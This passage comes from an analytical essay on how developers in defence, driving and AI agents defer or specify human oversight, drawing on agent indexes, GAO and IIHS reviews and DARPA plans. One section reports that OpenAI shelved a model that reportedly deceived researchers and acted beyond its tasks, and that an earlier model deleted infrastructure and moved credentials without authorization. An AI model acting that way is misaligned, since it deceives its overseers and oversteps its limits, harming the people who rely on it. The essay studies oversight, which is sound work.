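| How long do they have? | As long as they like when the agent asks, but only until its next action when it doesn't | The same, except that they may be away when it acts without asking |
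| What can they stop? | Any step, by taking over, and any action they are asked to approve | The whole task, any action they are asked to approve, and access to particular sites |
| How did anyone test this? | OpenAI tested the model and its monitor, but reported no test of users | The help pages give no results |

Some of these protections work even if the user pays no attention. The model can refuse a bank transfer, and the sign-in form hides the password. Confirmation works only if the agent recognizes when to ask and the user reads the request. If the agent doesn't ask, only a user who is watching can prevent the mistake. Users are less likely to be watching the latest version, because they can leave while it works.

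Operator comes close to the "specified before launch" outcome. Like GM with Super Cruise, OpenAI decided what the supervisor would do and built the controls before release, but it published no evidence that ordinary people could do the job. If the oversight design catches up only once it has been tested with users, the lag is almost two years and still growing. OpenAI could run such a test by planting wrong dates, prices and recipients in confirmation requests and counting how many users approve them.

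### The release of GPT-6.1 Astra

A confirmation request is useful only if the agent describes its action honestly and respects the answer. In September 2026, OpenAI held back a model that had trouble being honest and staying within its instructions.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. It was supposed to work much better than GPT-6 Astra without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). But in internal tests, it reportedly tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Reuters reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards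 in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

This is a rare example of a developer giving up a planned launch because of test results, before customers had used the product. OpenAI probably lost less by this than a company with nothing else to sell would have. It had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other models the week before.

OpenAI had also released a model with similar problems, GPT-5.6 Sol, in June. According to NeuralTrust, a security company, OpenAI reported in the system card that the model took unauthorized actions more often than GPT-5.5, including deleting infrastructure and moving credentials. It is unclear whether GPT-6.1 Astra behaved worse than GPT-5.6 Sol or whether OpenAI had raised its standards since then.

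GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that month, OpenAI said stricter safety requirements were slowing its releases. That explains the delay, but not how the company fixed the model. It is not clear whether OpenAI retrained GPT-6.1 Astra or started from another version, or how the two models compare on the tests the earlier one failed.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

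OpenAI chose to design supervision into Operator, but Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require developers to build "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for problems, guard against automation bias, overrule its output and stop it safely. The article does not set a minimum time to react or explicitly require a test of whether supervisors catch mistakes. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them because the technical standards that companies needed were late. They will now apply from December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A general browser agent is not automatically high-risk, but one that a company uses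 to screen job applicants could be.

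## How often oversight is left unspecified

Nobody appears to have counted how often developers in defence, driving and AI agents put systems into use without a complete oversight design. To do so, a researcher would need a list of demonstrations drawn up before their outcomes were known. The researcher would check each system against the five questions when people began using it, then check again some years later to see which unanswered questions had been answered.

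Several groups have counted similar gaps within a single field, but their figures don't show how often demonstrations defer the question of human oversight.

### What the makers of AI agents publish

The AI Agent Index is a public database run by researchers at MIT, Cambridge and other universities. Its latest edition, described in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, records 45 kinds of information about each of 30 products as of 31 December 2025. The researchers chose general-purpose agents that were publicly available and had either attracted wide interest or come from a prominent developer.

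Thirteen of the 30 agents had what the researchers call frontier levels of autonomy. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, developers disclosed a safety evaluation of the agent itself for only four of those 13: ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Developers more often test the underlying model, which reveals less because an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and permissions.

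The other nine may also have had tested oversight. The researchers relied on public information and did not test the products. They wrote "None found" when they could find nothing and reserved "None" for a confirmed absence. They gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, but 23 per cent responded, and only four of the 30 entries received substantive comments. A company may have run tests that it never published. HubSpot, for example, had an outside firm try to break into its Breeze agents but released neither the method nor the results.

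Disclosing safety information does not prove that oversight is good. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight of the index's safety fields, yet most testers in a later Anthropic experiment approved a dangerous command.

Twenty of the 30 products in the index had a documented way to pause or stop the agent. Four others acted by themselves but had no documented way to do this: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, a customer who wants to stop one agent has to stop them all or withdraw the whole deployment. Staufer and colleagues found that users of Perplexity's Comet browser could not easily intervene between giving it a task and getting the result.

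Information about monitoring was patchier. Ten products showed a detailed record of the agent's actions and reasoning, and six gave only a summary of the reasoning. For many business agents, the public documents did not make clear whether a customer could follow an individual run. This matters because people are unlikely to use a stop button if they don't know the agent is running, and agents on six of the business platforms can start when an email arrives or a database changes and then work with no person involved.

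*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), the first edition of the index, covered more agents in less depth, examining 67 as of 31 December 2024. The table compares what developers had published at the end of each year.

| Published information | 67 agents, end of 2024 | 30 agents, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy or framework | 13 (19%) | 15 (50%) |
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | 5 (7%) | 5 (17%) |
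| Safety testing by outsiders | 6 (9%) | 3 (10%) |
| A way to pause or stop the agent | No total reported | 20 (67%) |

The change in the sample could explain most of the rise in the percentages, so the rise may not mean that developers became more open. Five agents had published internal results in each year. The first edition included 18 academic projects, and Casper and colleagues noted that most formal safety testing came from a few large companies. An index that concentrates on prominent products will therefore show a higher rate of testing even if no company changes what it does. The researchers also kept only nine information fields the same between the two editions.

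### Military demonstrations that reached users

GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2002) comes closer to following a set of demonstrations from start to finish. It covers the ACTD projects, the quick prototype trials that included Predator. The Pentagon had begun 99 of them by then. GAO examined 24 and found that 21 had passed at least some technology to users. Thirteen led to formal purchases, and in the other eight the users kept the prototypes.

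GAO saw this as a sign of success because it wanted to know whether useful equipment was reaching the troops. It also means that questions left open at a demonstration usually still matter afterward. If seven in eight projects put something into use, someone will usually have to operate it before long, even if no one has decided how that should be done.

GAO described some of the operating questions that remained open:

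- In Joint Countermine, a project on clearing sea mines and obstacles from landing areas, nobody had demonstrated how to launch and recover some of the equipment or handle its explosives. Several systems had never run on the craft that would carry them. Users also found one clearing device slow and hard to operate remotely.
- A project on tools for human intelligence went through five operational managers. The person in that post had to work out how troops would use the system and judge whether it was worth having.
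- Two projects never produced a transition strategy, which should have covered testing and support. In both, users kept the prototypes anyway.

The Pentagon also had no specific criteria for judging whether a prototype was useful, so the assessments varied widely in scope and quality. For some projects, GAO could find no documentation of the assessment. Anyone trying to count how many of these projects deferred the question of supervision would have trouble establishing what the Pentagon had decided about it and when.

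The figure of 21 out of 24 is not direct evidence about oversight, which GAO did not set out to measure. Many of the items didn't need oversight. One project tested 128 pieces of equipment for fighting in cities, and the ones users liked included ladders and knee pads. A useful rate would count only the systems that act by themselves to some degree.

The Pentagon responded to such problems partly by grading each technology on a nine-point readiness scale, from paper studies to equipment proven in its intended setting. It also began to require a transition manager and a plan before approving new projects. Writing the plan gave someone an occasion to think about supervision. The readiness scale grades the equipment, so a project could score well before anyone had tested the operators.

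### Twenty-eight air-defence systems

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, catalogued the automated features of 28 air-defence systems from around the world. They then looked closely at four that had brought down the wrong aircraft: Patriot and the systems that brought down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020.

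They concluded that as machines took over more of the work, operators went from actively controlling the system to passively supervising it, and ended up with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". In their view, an operator needs to understand how the system picks targets, understand the situation around it, and be able to question the system's choice and abort the attack. Patriot crews in 2003 fell short on at least the last two.

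Bode and Watts selected the four because they had failed, so dividing four by 28 would not give a failure rate, let alone a rate of deferral. A system with no known shootdown may be just as badly supervised but less used. At least 89 militaries operate air defences, so the same equipment may have well-trained crews in one country and poorly trained ones in another, which a catalogue of equipment can't show.

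Bode and Watts argue that decades of practice have made passive supervision seem normal, although no government has said so openly. They favour a new treaty on autonomous weapons, so they have a position to defend, but Patriot's history fits their account. If they are right, a researcher who counted deferrals from official documents would miss many of them, because the documents would name an operator and present the question of oversight as settled.

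### Safeguards in partly automated cars

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) tested the products themselves, so its results do not depend on what companies choose to publish. Its *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) covers 14 systems from nine carmakers. IIHS rated none of them good, one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor.

To test driver monitoring, engineers covered the camera, hid the driver's face, looked down and took their hands off the wheel. In cars that allow hands-free driving, they also held a foam block about the size of a phone. The system was supposed to stay off in these conditions, or issue an alert if it was already running.

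Other tests measured how the car responded when the driver stopped paying attention. It had to give two kinds of warning, such as a sound and a light, within 10 seconds. Within 20 seconds it had to add a third or begin an emergency slowdown, and by 35 seconds it had to be slowing down. It also had to call for help and lock the driver out of the automation for the rest of the trip.

The table counts the ratings from IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards* for the parts of the test most directly related to supervision.

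| Rating | Overall | Driver monitoring | Attention reminders | Emergency procedures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Acceptable | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Marginal | 2 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Poor | 11 | 8 | 7 | 3 |

GM's Super Cruise had the only good rating for emergency procedures, and its attention reminders were also rated good. But IIHS rated its driver monitoring poor. It also found that Super Cruise, like Tesla's systems, stopped steering whenever the driver adjusted the car's path by hand, a fault NHTSA had criticized in Autopilot. GM had decided how to supervise drivers before it launched Super Cruise, but by these standards it still did part of the job badly. The ratings therefore measure the quality of the safeguards, not whether the carmaker specified them in time.

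The IIHS tests also used an engineer pretending to be inattentive. Ford's BlueCruise received a good rating for its attention reminders, which came promptly when the test driver looked away and didn't look back. In the San Antonio crash, brief glances at the road had kept resetting those reminders. IIHS showed that most of the equipment was weak even under simple conditions, but the tests can't measure how often ordinary drivers would miss a hazard.

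The sample was also small, with 14 systems from nine car models, five of which offered two systems each. IIHS did not weight the results by sales, and it tested Tesla software that predated the December 2023 recall.

IIHS does not appear to have published a second round. Its table still listed the same 14 systems in January 2026, and its announcements from May to October 2026 add none. Its overview of its rating programmes (IIHS, 2025) omits the safeguards without explanation. The ratings don't show whether systems have improved as rapidly as the institute's president, David Harkey, expected in 2024. He expected rapid improvement because at least one system did well in each category and some of the faults needed only a software update.

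### A robot vehicle that nobody had to supervise

The agent index and the car ratings cover only products that reached the market, so they leave out projects that ended earlier. Some of those projects also had no oversight design, including one in DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, which ran from 1983 to 1993.

DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) was a plan to spend about $600 million over five years on what it called machine intelligence. The money would go towards three military applications: a driverless land vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help commanders run a battle from an aircraft carrier. DARPA intended to show progress through increasingly sophisticated demonstrations.

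The plan acknowledged that supervision would be a problem. It said defence against nuclear missiles would have to work so fast that "almost complete reliance" on automation was likely, even though the decisions would be complex and unpredictable. It also reported that commanders worried about how autonomous systems would behave as peace turned into war, when the rules for using force can change quickly.

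Little of this concern carried over to the vehicle. The plan described the vehicle in detail but mentioned no supervisor and no means of stopping it. DARPA wanted a machine that could plan a route of up to 50 kilometres across country and drive it at up to 60 km/h, possibly for reconnaissance, carrying ammunition or delivering weapons. The plan estimated that the navigation software would need about 6,500 rules and that the vision system would need at least 10 billion computer instructions a second. It also set limits on the computers' weight and power consumption.

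DARPA was more specific about the human's role in the other two applications. The pilot's assistant would act on its own only when the pilot had arranged this beforehand, and DARPA planned to try it in simulators with representative combat pilots. The carrier system would suggest courses of action and explain them, and the commander would choose. Both were tools for a particular person, so their designers had to think about what that person would do, while the designers of a vehicle with nobody aboard did not have to.

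This omission was easy to defend in a research plan, because the computers the vehicle needed did not exist and DARPA warned that it might switch to an underwater vehicle. The military never fielded the land vehicle, so nobody had to decide who would watch it or how they would stop it. This case fits the "lapsed" outcome. The question came up again when DARPA began holding races for driverless vehicles in 2004, and by then the agency supplied a stop switch and staff to use it.

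The cases of deferred oversight that are easiest to study make a poor sample for estimating how common deferral is. Patriot, Uber's test cars and Autopilot are well documented largely because people died and investigators could demand records. Replit's missing safeguard became widely known because a customer lost his database. The Strategic Computing vehicle hurt nobody, and no board of inquiry took evidence about its design, so it would not appear in a history of automation accidents.

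### How famous accidents distort the rate

Suppose 20 companies each demonstrate a robot, and eight of them have no oversight design. Some of the robots never go into use. Of those that do, a few have accidents that make the news.

| | Oversight deferred | Oversight specified | Total | Share deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated | 8 | 12 | 20 | 40% |
| Went into use | 5 | 10 | 15 | 33% |
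| Had a famous accident | 3 | 1 | 4 | 75% |

Companies deferred oversight in two in five of all the demonstrations and for one in three of the robots in use. Studying only the famous accidents would give a misleadingly high figure of three companies in four.

The size of the error depends on how dangerous deferral is. Let *p* be the share of robots in use whose makers deferred oversight, and let *r* be how many times likelier those robots are to have a famous accident. The share of deferrals among the accidents is then:

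*rp* / (*rp* + 1 − *p*)

In the example, *p* is one third. Three of the five robots without an oversight design had accidents, compared with one of the ten others, so *r* is six and the formula gives 75 per cent. If deferral made no difference to safety, *r* would be one, and robots without an oversight design would make up the same share of accidents as of robots in use. The more deferral raises the risk of an accident, the more a list of accidents overstates how common deferral is.

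The historian cannot correct for this without knowing *r*. Suppose 75 per cent of the robots in accidents lacked an oversight design. If deferral only doubled the risk (*r* = 2), 60 per cent of all robots in use would have lacked one. If it made accidents ten times likelier (*r* = 10), the figure would be 23 per cent. To find out which is closer, someone would have to examine the 11 robots that went into use and never made the news.

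Investigators can add to the distortion because they look harder for gaps in supervision after an accident than anyone does when a robot has worked for years without one. They will probably find some, since few arrangements would satisfy all five questions under close examination.

A list of accidents can also make the number of deferrals look smaller than it is. The historian in the example finds only three of the eight companies that deferred oversight. Of the other five, three abandoned their robots, and two still use theirs with no oversight design and have so far been lucky enough to avoid an accident.
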